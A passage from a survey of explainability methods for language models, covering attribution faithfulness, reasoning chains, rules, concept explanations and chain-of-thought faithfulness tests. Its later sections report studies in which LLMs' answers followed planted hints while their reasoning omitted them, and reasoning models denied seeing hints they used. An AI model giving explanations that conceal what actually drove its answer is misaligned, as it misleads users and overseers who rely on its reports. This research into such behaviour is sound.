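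Most such tests delete words and check how much the output changes. Removing the highest-scoring words should change it a lot (comprehensiveness), and keeping only those words should change it little (sufficiency). LLMs complicate the comprehensiveness test because they can write plausible text from memory. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that this limits how much the output changes when important sentences are removed.

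A faithfulness test can also favour a method just because it gives many words high scores. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a popular test that blanks out words at random but is more likely to keep those with higher scores. A method that scores many words highly therefore keeps more of the text, so the output changes less. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and integrated gradients kept 18, and the random scores did better on sufficiency (0.132 versus 0.089).

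Huang and Chan corrected this by making every method keep the same expected share of words, and compared eight methods with random scores on a Llama and a Mistral model. Their own method had the best average comprehensiveness, but on each model random scores beat at least two of the eight on that measure. No method was consistently best on sufficiency, and the methods mostly beat random scores only when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the methods rank the top words wrongly or the models need more context. Either way, the results are a reason to doubt that a few highlighted words can account for an LLM's output.

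For smaller models, *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents software that compares eight attribution methods. Dhaini and colleagues tested it on a sentiment classifier, using 2,000 film reviews in which people had marked the phrases that justified each label. SHAP came closest to the human markings, and integrated gradients gave some of the most concentrated scores. Dhaini and colleagues name DeepLIFT, a relative of integrated gradients, as the most faithful method, but their results are more mixed. Plain gradients scored best on two of the four faithfulness measures, and DeepLIFT and LIME on one each. Plain gradients came last on the measure where DeepLIFT scored best, so a developer's choice of method could depend on which measure they use.

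Deletion tests also have the baseline problem, since they must put something in place of what they delete. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), which studies image models, proves that the choice of replacement changes which method scores best, even for a linear model.

In one experiment in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained two language models, BERT and ModernBERT, on random sequences of full stops and commas with random labels. No position or symbol carried any information about the label, so the top scores should have been spread evenly. With ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the sequence, while integrated gradients favoured full stops over commas. The models may have caused some of this bias, but methods applied to the same model disagreed, so at least some of the methods must have added bias of their own. Highlighting on the first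 word of a review may therefore partly reflect the method.

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can meet all of a small set of reasonable requirements. They advise publishing the baseline and other assumptions with every set of scores. This would not settle which method is right, but it would let readers see what the scores measure.

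### Why the format spread

Feature attribution became popular despite these problems largely because it is convenient. LIME and SHAP only send texts to a model and read its outputs, so they work on any classifier, including one whose owner keeps its internals secret. Gradients and attention require access to the model's internals, but any neural classifier has gradients. None of these methods requires human-written explanations, which a model that explains itself in sentences may need for training.

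Free software for feature attribution is also easy to find. Public code exists for Ribeiro and colleagues' method and for Lundberg and Lee's, SHAP. Madsen and colleagues attribute SHAP's popularity to its software library as well as its mathematics. Dhaini and colleagues count 22 attribution methods in another library, Captum. The scores are also easy to display in colour, although readers often misread the colours. In later surveys, feature attribution makes up a smaller share of the research.

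Some researchers may have chosen what to look for based on convenience. Balkır and colleagues searched a large archive of NLP papers for studies that used explanations to investigate unfair bias in models. They found only a handful. All of these used feature attribution, and all but one applied it to just a few examples as a demonstration.

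## Tuples and graphs, rules, and concepts

Highlighting can mark the words behind a prediction, but it doesn't show how the model combined them. Tuples and graphs, rules, and concepts can show more about how the model did this. Each of these three formats had about a tenth of the weight in Shen and Huang's survey.

### Chains and trees

Consider the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" A knowledge graph, which is a database of facts, stores each fact as a triple made up of two things and the relation between them. Two triples answer the question:

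- (Dallas, is in the state of, Texas)
- (Texas, has the capital, Austin)

The second triple starts where the first one ends, so together they form the chain Dallas → Texas → Austin. Researchers call each link a hop and such questions multi-hop. A reader can check each link separately, whereas highlighting "Dallas" and "capital" would leave out Texas.

The facts are often in ordinary documents instead of a database. Chen, Lin and Durrett (2019), in *Multi-hop Question Answering via Reasoning Chains*, built a system that takes a question and several documents and returns a short chain of sentences leading to the answer. One question is which government position was held by the actress who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. A good chain starts with the sentence that names Shirley Temple as the actress, followed by one about her government career.

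To make training examples, Chen and colleagues linked any two sentences that share a name or appear in the same paragraph, then searched for chains of linked sentences from the question to the answer. The trained system has to find chains in new documents without these links. Its best chain had two sentences on average and contained the answer 76% of the time. In one failure, the system went directly to the sentence with the answer, apparently because of overlapping words such as "South Korean", and the chain did not justify the answer.

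A list of sentences also leaves the reader to work out how they fit together. An entailment tree writes out the conclusions in between. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, trained a language model to produce such trees. Asked whether cheese will melt in the fridge, one version gave an explanation that amounts to this:

1. Refrigerators cool things, and things in a cold place stay cold. So things in a refrigerator stay cold.
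2. The cheese is in the refrigerator. So the cheese will stay cold.
3. Cold objects do not melt in the cold. So the cheese will not melt.

The training data came from three annotators, who wrote 1,840 trees for school science questions in about 600 paid hours. The model's trees matched the annotators' trees perfectly 35% of the time when it received exactly the facts it needed, and 26% of the time when it received 30 facts, most of them irrelevant. The rate fell to 2.9% when the model had to draw on a large collection of facts, partly because the search step found only two thirds of the necessary facts on average. The automatic scores are somewhat too low, since the same facts can often fit together in several valid ways. Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 trees from the easiest task themselves and accepted 58%.

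Ribeiro, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Entailment Tree Explanations via Iterative Retrieval-Generation Reasoner*, searched for facts and built the tree one step at a time. They reported a gain of around 300% in overall correctness, but a gain of that size over 2.9% would still leave nearly nine in ten trees imperfect. Today's LLMs are far stronger than the models in either study, and researchers now give them longer arguments. *ARCHE* (2025) has LLMs turn the introduction of a scientific paper into a reasoning tree. Software then checks the tree and sends it back for correction if its structure is invalid.

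These trees don't necessarily explain a model's behaviour. *ARCHE*'s trees describe the reasoning in a paper. Dalvi and colleagues' system receives the correct answer along with the question, so its tree can show why the answer is right, but not how any model reached it.

### Whether the model used the chain it displays

A model can display a correct chain of supporting facts that it did not use to reach its answer. *Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) gives the example of a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. Only one sentence in the documents dates a country's independence, so a model can answer "India" from that sentence alone. It can separately pick out the sentence about the start of the Cold War because the question mentions it. A reader would see the right answer and both supporting facts, although the model never compared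 the dates.

Trivedi and colleagues' test runs the model twice, each time with one of the two facts removed, and keeps the more confident answer. If that answer is still correct, the model did not need to connect the facts. XLNet, a large language model of the time, scored 72 out of 100 on HotpotQA, a collection of multi-hop questions, but they could attribute only about 18 of those points to connected reasoning.

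One remedy is to compute the answer from the chain. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, give the example of a question about American directors who have worked with winners of the Oscar for best actor. An LLM first chooses a chain of relations that leads from the award to its winners and on to their directors, then a second chain for checking each director's nationality. The system turns both chains into a database query, whose result is the answer.

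Earlier systems relied on the LLM's memory for some of this work, so an error such as mistaking the British director Tom Hooper for an American could go unnoticed. They also kept only a few items at each step. If a system keeps three of the 97 winners in the example, it loses every director who worked only with the other 94.

Liu and colleagues score an answer 1 if it came entirely from the graph, 0.5 if the LLM had to interpret partial results, and 0 if it came from the LLM's memory. On a set of complex questions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the LLM, two earlier systems averaged 30.3 and 37.1 out of 100, and the new one averaged 69.1. The usual accuracy scores would not reveal this difference, because they also credit correct answers from the LLM's memory. On an easier set of questions, the same LLM scored 47.7 for accuracy without access to the graph.

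Even with a perfect score, the chain doesn't show why the LLM chose its relations, and the facts in the graph may be wrong or out of date. Because of this second problem, *Bounded Path Context* (2026) warns against treating stored paths as guarantees of factual correctness, though it recommends them for audits. The guarantee is weaker still in systems such as *Reasoning on Graphs* (2023), which puts paths from the graph into the prompt and asks an LLM to answer from them, because nothing forces the LLM to follow them.

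When an LLM answers from memory, researchers have to look for the chain in its internal states. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, studied prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They tested whether the model internally recalled Stevie Wonder and then used his identity to find his mother. For some types of relation, they found evidence of this path in more than 80% of prompts, but the evidence for the second step was only moderate on average. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) points out that a model can also answer correctly because two names often appear together in its training data. For example, it might link Dallas with Austin without using Texas as the intermediate step.

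Later experiments intervened on the middle step. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses graphs whose nodes are features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that tend to respond to one idea. An LLM described each feature from texts that activate it and grouped related features. In 97 of 100 two-step questions about capitals, this procedure found a group for the middle step, such as Texas. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the right answer, and amplifying it raised that probability.

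*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also automated the description of such graphs, and tested its system on questions about capitals because earlier studies had found the same two steps in several models. In *MicroLens* (2026), replacing Texas with California inside a small Gemma model changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento. So there is good evidence that the model uses the displayed chain for this question.

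Longer chains are more doubtful because they may present the steps in an order that the model didn't follow. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the earliest layer at which they could read each step from a model's internal states. On four-step questions, they could read Llama 3's final answer at layer 4.2 on average, before the first middle step at layer 5.6. They saw no such reversal on two-step questions. As with probing, however, a model doesn't necessarily use the information that researchers can read from it.

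### Anchors, precision and coverage

Chains explain one answer at a time. A rule also applies to other inputs, so readers need to know how many it covers and how often it is right about them. Anchors, a method that the creators of LIME published in 2018, looks for a few words in a text that are enough to keep the model's prediction the same. Suppose the film classifier has labelled these ten invented reviews:

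| Review | Model's label |
|---|---|
| handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama | positive |
| handsome, moving drama | positive |
| handsome costume drama | positive |
| handsome but hollow thriller | negative |
| handsome and funny | positive |
| tedious family drama | negative |
| gripping courtroom drama | positive |
| noisy, hollow thriller | negative |
| warm and funny comedy | positive |
| dull police drama | negative |

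A rule's coverage is the share of all texts that meet its condition. Its precision is the share of those texts that get the same label as the text being explained (here, the first review). *MAnchors* (2025) describes coverage as the size of the region where the rule applies, and precision as how reliably the rule preserves the prediction.

| Words the review must contain | Reviews that qualify | Of these, positive | Coverage | Precision |
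|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 100% | 60% |
| "drama" | 6 | 4 | 60% | 67% |
| "handsome" | 5 | 4 | 50% | 80% |
| "handsome" and "drama" | 3 | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| All five words of the first review | 1 | 1 | 10% | 100% |

Each added condition removes some exceptions but also leaves fewer reviews to which the rule applies. Anchors settles this trade by setting a minimum precision, τ, and looking for the rule with the greatest coverage that meets it:

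choose the words A that maximize coverage(A), subject to precision(A) ≥ τ

The answer is "handsome" and "drama" with τ at 95%, and "handsome" alone with τ at 80%. The right threshold depends on the purpose. A cinema manager who wants a rough idea of the classifier might accept an 80% rule that covers half the reviews, while a developer testing a fix might want a rule without exceptions.

A bad rule can look perfect in a small sample. The single-word rule "unfulfilling" has a precision of 100% in this set because only one review contains the word and the model labelled it positive. Anchors therefore generates many altered copies of the text that keep the chosen words and vary the others, and it requires the rule to meet the threshold with high probability. As with Shapley values, there are usually too many sets of words to test them all. According to Madsen and colleagues, the method starts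 with single words, keeps the most promising candidates and adds one word at a time.

Measuring coverage on altered copies changes what it means. According to *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022), words vary independently in the copies, so maximizing coverage means choosing the shortest rule that is precise enough. High coverage may therefore be a poor guide to how many real reviews the rule will apply to. In our example, "handsome" and "funny" might rarely occur together, but a rule containing both would count as no narrower than any other two-word rule.

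*A Sea of Words* (2022) gives an example of a four-word rule for text, with a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. It also analyses which words an idealized version of Anchors picks to explain classifiers simple enough that the right answer is known. For a linear classifier, this version picks the words with the largest positive weights, after adjusting the weights in favour of rarer words. A rare word could therefore displace a common word that contributed more. For a classifier made of simple if-then rules, the explanations are meaningful, but they can leave out a word that occurs too many times in the text.

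Anchors also needs many runs of the model for each explanation. *MAnchors* speeds it up by storing the rules found for earlier inputs and adapting them to new ones.

An anchor gives a sufficient condition. "Handsome" and "drama" are enough for a positive label in the ten reviews, but "warm and funny comedy" gets the same label without either word. The critic who wrote the review can't learn from the anchor which change would produce a negative label.

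### Adversarial rules and programs

Semantically equivalent adversarial rules describe changes in wording that flip a model's prediction when they should not. The rules build on single paraphrases, such as one in an example by Madsen and colleagues. Their hypothetical model labels the review "we never feel anything for these characters" negative with a probability of 0.95. Replacing "feel anything" with "empathize" lowers the probability of a negative label to 0.11, even though the meaning has hardly changed.

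To find such cases, the method samples rewordings from a paraphrasing model, *q*, and keeps those that change the label and score at least 0.8 on this measure of similarity:

S(original, paraphrase) = min(1, q(paraphrase | original) / q(original | original))

The division corrects for sentence length, since long sentences are less probable than short ones, whatever they mean. If the same replacement flips the label in many texts, researchers can state it as a rule, such as "replacing 'film' with 'movie' can change the label".

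The trade-off between accuracy and reach is different here. Suppose 1,000 reviews contain "film" and the replacement changes the model's label for 30 of them. The rule is wrong for 97% of the reviews, but it is still valuable as a bug report because it shows a developer a fault that affects 30 reviews, and the developer can then add reworded examples to the training data. The rule's value depends on the quality of the paraphrases, since a changed label may be correct if the paraphrasing model alters the meaning.

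A rule can also be a program that the system runs to get its answer. Madsen and colleagues describe neural module networks, which can translate a question about a paragraph into a program such as find-max-num(filter(find())). For a question about the longest field goal in the first half of a football game, the program would find the field goals, keep those from the first half and return the largest number. If the answer comes from the second half, a reader can see that the filter step failed. But neural networks write the program and carry out its steps, and the explanation doesn't show how they do either.

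Describing a whole model takes a set of rules, and each exception makes the set longer. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that rules are easier to interpret if they are small and do not overlap. If one rule labels reviews containing "handsome" positive and another labels reviews containing "hollow" negative, a reader cannot tell how the model classifies "handsome but hollow thriller". As an alternative, the paper mentions training simple logical rules together with the model, so that the rules do not reduce its accuracy.

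### From dictionary definitions to internal features

Shen and Huang's concept category covers work that converts a model's representations into terms people can understand. One of the two papers they cite, by Ting-Yun Chang and Yun-Nung Chen, generates a dictionary definition from the numbers that represent a word in its context. For "drama" in "suspense drama", the output might be "a serious play or film". In a sentence about office gossip, the same word would have different numbers and should get a different definition. Such a definition can show that the model misinterpreted a word, but not whether the word affected the prediction.

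Much of today's work on concepts asks that second question. In 2018 Kim and colleagues introduced TCAV, which tests a concept that the researcher chooses. For the film classifier, a researcher would proceed as follows:

1. Collect some texts that praise how a film looks and some texts that do not.
2. Run them through the classifier and record its internal states.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction from one group to the other is the concept activation vector.
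4. Take reviews that the model labels positive, and calculate whether moving their internal states slightly in that direction would raise the probability of "positive".

If it would for 90 of 100 reviews, visual praise gets a score of 0.9. The result depends on the examples. If the texts that praise a film's looks also tend to praise its acting, the vector will mix the two ideas.

Sparse autoencoders need no list of concepts. They aim to separate the features that share neurons because of superposition. A second network learns to rewrite each internal state *x* as a sum of directions *d* from a very long list:

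x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Training penalizes reconstruction errors and large values of *a*, so nearly all the *a*'s are zero for any given text. Each direction is a feature. Researchers or an LLM name each feature, for example "Texas" or "visual beauty", after looking at the texts that activate it most.

The names are guesses. Patel and colleagues, whose features come from a method closely related to sparse autoencoders, had an LLM describe each feature from only five texts and the words that the feature promotes or suppresses. They then tested whether another LLM could use a group's description to pick out one of its members from ten features. It succeeded 93% of the time with their automatic groups and 67% with groups made by people, compared with 10% by chance. But a label can distinguish features from one another and still be too vague to explain anything. On arithmetic questions, Patel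 and colleagues found their labels too coarse to capture what other research had established about how the model works internally.

### Concept bottlenecks

The self-explaining film classifier that rates looks, plot and acting is a concept bottleneck model, and people choose its concepts in advance. Suppose it rates the same review, "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", from −1 to 1 on each concept. The numbers are invented.

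First, a neural network reads the review and gives it 0.9 for looks, −0.4 for plot and 0 for acting. The model then multiplies each rating by a fixed weight and adds the results:

2.4 × 0.9 + 1.6 × (−0.4) + 1.0 × 0 = 1.52

A standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−1.52)), converts the total into a probability of 0.82 for "positive".

A developer can test what went wrong by correcting a rating, which highlighted words would not allow. "Unfulfilling" arguably deserves −1 for plot, not −0.4. With that change the total is 0.56 and the probability 0.64. The label is still positive, so the plot rating was only part of the problem, and the weight on looks is probably too high.

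The design works only if the list of concepts is good. If a review is positive because of its jokes and the list has no entry for humour, the model will either misclassify the review or encode the humour in another rating. If training rewards only the final label, nothing ensures that the rating called "looks" measures only looks. Getting reliable ratings usually means paying people to rate many reviews for each concept.

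### Estimating the effect of a concept

The effect of a concept can also be measured from outside, on any model. The principle is to change the concept, leave everything else alone and compare the outputs:

effect on one text = f(text with the concept changed) − f(original text)

If "drab but unfulfilling suspense drama" gets a probability of 0.24, the effect of changing the looks from good to bad is 0.24 − 0.82 = −0.58. For a global explanation, researchers average such effects over many texts. Effects of −0.58, −0.30 and −0.02 on three reviews average −0.30, although the prediction for the third review hardly changed.

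It is difficult to change one concept in a text and leave everything else the same. Suppose a company wants to know how an applicant's gender affects a model that screens CVs. Replacing "she" with "he" may not be enough, because gender can also affect a person's education and jobs. It is unclear whether the altered CV should keep the same education or show the education the applicant would have had as a man. Nobody can observe the CV that a real applicant would have had if their gender were different.

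Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this problem by inventing the applicants. They write equations that specify how each concept depends on others and on chance. In the CV data, for example, gender influences an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience. GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from the concept values, an invented persona and a template. To create the altered version, they take three steps:

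1. Keep the persona, the template and all the chance values from the original.
2. Set the chosen concept to its new value.
3. Recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

Their other two datasets are interviews with nurses, used to predict workplace violence, and medical forum posts, used to detect diseases. The three datasets contain more than 3,200 pairs of original and altered texts, most about 300 words long. Toker and colleagues ran five models on the pairs to obtain reference effects, then tested how well eight explanation methods could estimate those effects without seeing the altered texts. The table lists the seven methods that explain single predictions.

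| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error distance (0 is perfect) | Order-faithfulness (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Compares with a similar text that has the new concept value; a network trained on the same task judges similarity | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | The same, but judges similarity by the predicted probabilities of all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | The same, but looks for an exact match on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
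| ST Match | The same, with a general-purpose measure of sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | The same, with a network not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| CF Gen | An LLM rewrites the text with the new concept value | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | Erases the concept from the model's internal states | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Error distance measures how far the estimated effects are from the reference effects. Order-faithfulness measures how often a method correctly ranks two concept changes by the size of their effect on a given output. Random guessing would get about half of these comparisons right, so the last two methods did no better than chance. LEACE's figures come only from the disease data and from models whose internals are open.

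The best method gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong. It scored 0.88 on DeBERTa, a small model trained for the task, and 0.70 on GPT-4o. DeBERTa probably resembles the network that judges similarity, which would give the method an advantage it lacks with LLMs.

Errors of this size matter when someone uses a concept explanation to look for discrimination. Work experience, education and race had the largest effects on GPT-4o's judgements of CVs. The best method listed education, work experience and age, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed race. ConceptShap, the eighth method, combines concept activation vectors with Shapley values and ranks concepts for a whole model. In the two cases that Toker and colleagues list, it found only one of the three most influential concepts.

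The ranking of methods depends on the benchmark. On CEBaB, an earlier collection of restaurant reviews, LLM rewrites did better than matching. People wrote CEBaB's altered reviews by editing the originals, and Toker and colleagues suggest that LLMs are good at imitating such edits. LIBERTy may similarly favour matching, because the texts available for comparison come from the same artificial process as the test texts. The scores therefore don't show which method would work best on real CVs.

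Researchers can also use the altered texts to examine the models. Toker and colleagues added up how far each label's probability moved when a concept changed. For gender in the CV data, this total averaged 0.21 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for DeBERTa. They think safety training after the main training phase made GPT-4o less sensitive to demographic concepts.

### Why shares of concept papers are hard to compare

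Toker and colleagues define concept-based explanations as those that quantify how much an idea influences a prediction. This definition would exclude Chang and Chen's dictionary definitions, which Shen and Huang count as concept explanations. It would also exclude a list of named sparse-autoencoder features, unless someone also measured how the features affect the output. A TCAV study could count as a concept explanation, or as probing because it trains a classifier on internal states. If Shen and Huang applied both tags, they would split the study's weight between them.

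A later survey puts concept-level work at about 2% of the research, compared with a tenth in the earlier survey. The two surveys counted different things, so these figures do not show that interest in concepts fell. Measuring a trend would require tagging both collections of papers again with a single definition.

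## Free-text explanations and the arrival of large language models

Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) point out in *Teach Me to Explain* that explanations in ordinary sentences can bring in knowledge from outside the input and justify some labels that highlighting can't. For example, no particular word in a harmless comment shows that it isn't an attack, but one can write that it insults nobody. However, such explanations can easily be plausible without being faithful.

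### Models trained on human reasons

Early systems learned to explain from explanations that people had written. Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowdworkers explain how the sentences in about 570,000 pairs were related for *e-SNLI*. In each pair, the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One pair describes an adult holding a stick and an adult walking away empty-handed. The worker explained the contradiction by writing that holding a stick means using one's hands.

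The workers already knew the correct label. They highlighted the words they considered essential, then wrote a reason for the label using at least half of those words. Camburu and colleagues had workers redo the 11% of explanations that followed empty templates, such as repeating both sentences with "implies" in between. The researchers judged about 10% of a sample of 1,000 explanations to be wrong.

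These workers explained the correct label, not a model's prediction, so their explanations contain no information about how any model works. A model trained on these explanations learns what a person would write in support of a label. This makes its own explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful.

Camburu and colleagues tried two designs. Given the film review "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama", a predict-and-explain system would label it positive and then write an explanation for that label, such as "The review praises how the film looks." An explain-then-predict system would write the explanation first, and a separate network would then choose the label from the explanation alone. The table shows how the designs did on e-SNLI. Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs by hand.

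| Design | Correct labels | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | – |
| Predict-and-explain | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explain-then-predict | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explain-then-predict, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Writing the explanation first lowered accuracy by about two points but produced better explanations. It also guarantees that the label depends on the explanation. If a developer replaced the explanation with "The review finds the film unsatisfying", the labelling network would choose a label from that sentence alone.

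That network might still respond to an explanation's phrasing rather than its content. Wiegreffe and Marasović report that e-SNLI explanations largely follow templates specific to each label, and Camburu and colleagues' network could identify the label from a human explanation alone 96.8% of the time. A phrase such as "does not imply" may be enough to reveal the label. As with rationale extraction, the reader can't see why the other network wrote the explanation.

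Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019) came closer to current practice in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*. They trained GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, on human explanations of multiple-choice questions. For each new question, GPT completed the phrase "commonsense says", and a classifier used the question and GPT's sentence to choose an answer. The classifier answered 72.6% of the development questions correctly, compared with 63.8% without explanations. In a reversed version, GPT received the answer first and continued from the word "because". Rajani and colleagues called this "rationalization" and did not regard it as reasoning.

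Their name for the main version, "explain-and-then-predict", is confusing. The classifier also receives the question, so it can predict without using the explanation. Calderon and Reichart reserve "explain-then-predict" for systems that predict from the explanation alone, and classify systems like this one as "predict-and-explain".

The human explanations also varied in quality. Wiegreffe and Marasović found that in one version of Rajani and colleagues' dataset, the sentence "rivers flow trough valleys" is given as an incorrect explanation for 529 different questions. One person probably wrote all 529 explanations.

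### Reasons on request

LLMs made this special training unnecessary, and a growing share of explanation research has since focused on free text. A user can ask an LLM to explain its answer afterwards or to reason step by step before answering (chain of thought). Researchers call both kinds of explanation self-explanations.

Although a chain of thought comes before the answer, Calderon and Reichart class it as predict-and-explain because the LLM still has access to the question when it answers. Given the review of the suspense drama, an LLM might write two sentences about the disappointing plot and still answer "positive" because of the word "handsome".

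Herrewijnen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that self-explanations are faithful. An LLM generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to a record of how it arrived at that answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer that the user wanted to understand. Finally, LLMs tend to agree with their users and sometimes invent facts, and either tendency can produce a coherent but misleading explanation.

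### Hints that the explanation leaves out

A common test is to add something to the prompt that influences the answer, and then check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with text that suggested a particular answer. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), the models' answers shifted significantly towards the suggestion, but their reasoning did not mention it. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) adds that the models often justified wrong answers in their reasoning.

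*CRoS* (2026) describes a strict version of the test. For the film review, it would go like this:

1. Ask the LLM for a label without any hint, and keep the review only if the answer is correct (here, "negative").
2. Ask again with a false hint, such as "A critic I know thinks this review is positive."
3. If the LLM switches to "positive", check whether its reasoning acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer.

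score = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers

If the hint changes 50 answers and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those cases, the score is 20%. Starting from correct answers makes it more likely that the hint caused the switch, rather than an error the LLM would have made anyway. *CRoS* also uses open-ended questions, because with only two labels an LLM could easily give the hinted answer by chance.

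Chance also matters because an LLM may answer the same prompt differently each time. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) therefore removes a piece of information and samples several answers without it. The information counts as influential if few of these answers match the original one, and unclear cases get no score. By this definition, a hint has no influence if it points to the answer the LLM would have given anyway. A good score on any such test is limited evidence, because an explanation can mention the hint and be wrong about everything else.

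Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the model's written reasoning instead of the prompt. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people own a TV, 24% of those owners have at least four, and the model has to find the share of all the people who own at least four. The model multiplied the two numbers and correctly chose 7.2%. When an altered step gave the second number as 20%, the model continued from that step and calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and it chose 4.67%. Its answer to this question depended on the written reasoning.

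Lanham and colleagues tested how much a model's answers depend on its reasoning by cutting the reasoning short at various points and asking for the answer. The full reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On the easiest set, the model got 96% right with or without reasoning. Lanham and colleagues caution that reasoning written after the model has in effect settled on an answer can still be accurate. But there is less cause to trust it if the answer doesn't depend on it.

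### Results on newer models

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, are more likely than earlier LLMs to mention a hint that changed their answer. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compared the two groups using seven kinds of hint. When a hint had changed its answer, DeepSeek R1 mentioned it between 0% and 59% of the time, depending on the kind of hint. The range for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, was 0% to 7%. But *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* describes cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint while demonstrably using one.

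The hint test is becoming less informative because newer LLMs seldom switch their answers to follow hints, which leaves few cases to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that avoids this problem by measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

For example, an LLM reads a patient's profile, decides whether the patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Another LLM, the predictor, sees that decision and a second profile that differs in one or two features. It guesses what the first LLM will decide about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

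gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor's accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 LLMs, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases from health, business and ethics. Averaged over five predictors, every model's explanations helped prediction, with gains from 11% to 36.5%.

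An explanation could help in this test without drawing on self-knowledge, since a good guess about the model's reasons would also help. Mayne and colleagues checked this by substituting explanations from other LLMs that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with the substitutes. Models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This is evidence that LLMs have some special access to their own decisions. But the substitutes achieved about nine tenths of the gain, so most of the benefit doesn't require such access.

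Between 6% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong guess. In one moral dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men, or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the genders, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A reader of the first explanation would not have suspected that gender mattered. Explanations were least informative on moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and most informative on diabetes cases, where the average gain was 43%.

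Researchers can also ask an LLM for two explanations of the same decision and compare them. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) did this for decisions about whether two records describe the same thing. The LLMs scored the importance of each part of the input and also changed the input to reverse the decision. The parts that ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 scored highly overlapped little with the parts they changed, while Claude 4.6 was more consistent. A mismatch suggests that the explanations may be unfaithful but doesn't prove it, because even correct importance scores don't reliably show what would change a decision.

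It is unclear whether larger models explain themselves better. Lanham and colleagues found less faithful reasoning in larger models on most tasks. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own prediction would change, and larger models succeeded much more often (correlation with size: 0.87). Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size among smaller open models, but they saw no clear trend among commercial ones. These results may be compatible, since the tests measure different abilities. A larger model can answer more questions without written reasoning, which lowers its faithfulness score when researchers cut the reasoning short. It may also be better at predicting which edit will change its answer.

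### What quantization does to self-explanations

Many people run LLMs compressed by quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, for instance with 4 or 8 bits per number instead of 32, to save memory. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) investigated whether quantization damages self-explanations. They applied three quantization techniques to six open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, and used five datasets, including e-SNLI and film reviews.

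The models explained their answers in sentences or edited a text to get a different label. Wang and colleagues scored the quality of the results automatically and had 48 native English speakers rate a sample for trustworthiness and coherence. They checked the sentences for faithfulness with a hint test and CC-SHAP, a measure that compares how much each part of the input contributes to the answer and to the explanation. For the edited texts, they checked whether the model's label changed as intended.

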